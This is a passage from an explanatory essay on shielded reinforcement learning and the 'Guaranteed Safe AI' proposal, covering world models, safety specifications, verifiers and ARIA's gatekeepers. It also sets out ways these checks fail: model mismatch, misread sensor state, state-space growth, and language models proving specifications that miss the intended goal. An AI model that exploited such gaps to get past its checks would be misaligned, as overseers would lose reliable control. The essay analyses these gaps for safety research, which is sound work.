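All these proofs rely on a model of the environment. If the brakes fail for a single step when the vehicle is at $d = 3$ and $v = 3$, it reaches the wall at speed 3 and crashes in the next step, even though the shield allowed every action it took. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to include everything the real environment might do. The model can be much simpler than the environment as long as it includes every dangerous possibility.

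If no model is available, an agent can estimate one from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recomputes its shield every 1,000 episodes by default and makes pessimistic assumptions about what the agent hasn't yet learned. Early in training, safety depends mostly on those assumptions.

The shield also needs an accurate reading of the current state. If the sensor reports a distance of 3 when the true distance is 2, the shield lets a vehicle at speed 2 keep its speed, and a crash becomes unavoidable. Engineers can allow for such errors if a perception contract limits their size. The Sudoku agent that Han and colleagues trained can likewise make a forbidden move if it misreads the image.

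The number of states grows quickly with the number of objects. With 100 distances and 4 speeds, the wall example has 400 states. Six vehicles with 400 states each have about $4 \times 10^{15}$ combined states. Designers can leave out details that don't affect safety, but Pranger and Könighofer say that this takes considerable expertise and that their tool still handles only small state spaces.

Finally, a safe agent may still fail at its task. For example, a vehicle that never moves satisfies the wall specification. Ordinary shields enforce only rules of the form "this must never happen", so evidence that the agent completes its task has to come from tests or a separate proof, such as the one for the car in the valley.

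### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending this pattern to general AI systems. Their design has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. In the wall example, the three parts are the rules of motion, the requirement that $d$ never falls below 0, and the fixed-point computation. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Dalrymple has led a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, to build "gatekeepers" that check an AI's actions in particular domains.

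In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to a model and not to the physical world, and that the most serious threats are too complex to model well. One of his examples is a machine that makes DNA. Proving that it can never produce anything harmful would require a model of what DNA sequences do in the human body. A designer could instead prove that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list, but then safety depends on the people who approve them.

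Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered such criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the approach makes the assumptions behind a safety claim explicit so that others can examine them, but doesn't promise certainty about the physical world. She adds that its models can represent uncertainty and don't have to predict everything exactly.

Using a cautious model is a good answer to the objection that no model is perfect, since engineers already do this for bridges and aircraft. It is less convincing for an agent that can act in many ways. A cautious model has to include every outcome that cannot be ruled out, and the more outcomes it includes, the fewer actions can be proved safe. If a vehicle's brakes might fail at every step, the only safe speed is 0. An agent that sends emails affects the world through the people who read them, and nobody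 has a model that puts useful limits on how they might respond.

Supporters hope that AI systems will help write the models and specifications, which would reduce the work. People would still have to judge whether the results are right, and language models have already produced valid proofs for specifications that did not capture what was intended. The larger of Heck and colleagues' drone models has about 87,000 states, and VESPA ran out of memory on the cart-pole task. The proposal therefore looks most promising for systems such as power grids or laboratory machines, where an AI acts through a few well-understood controls and engineers can say precisely what must not happen.
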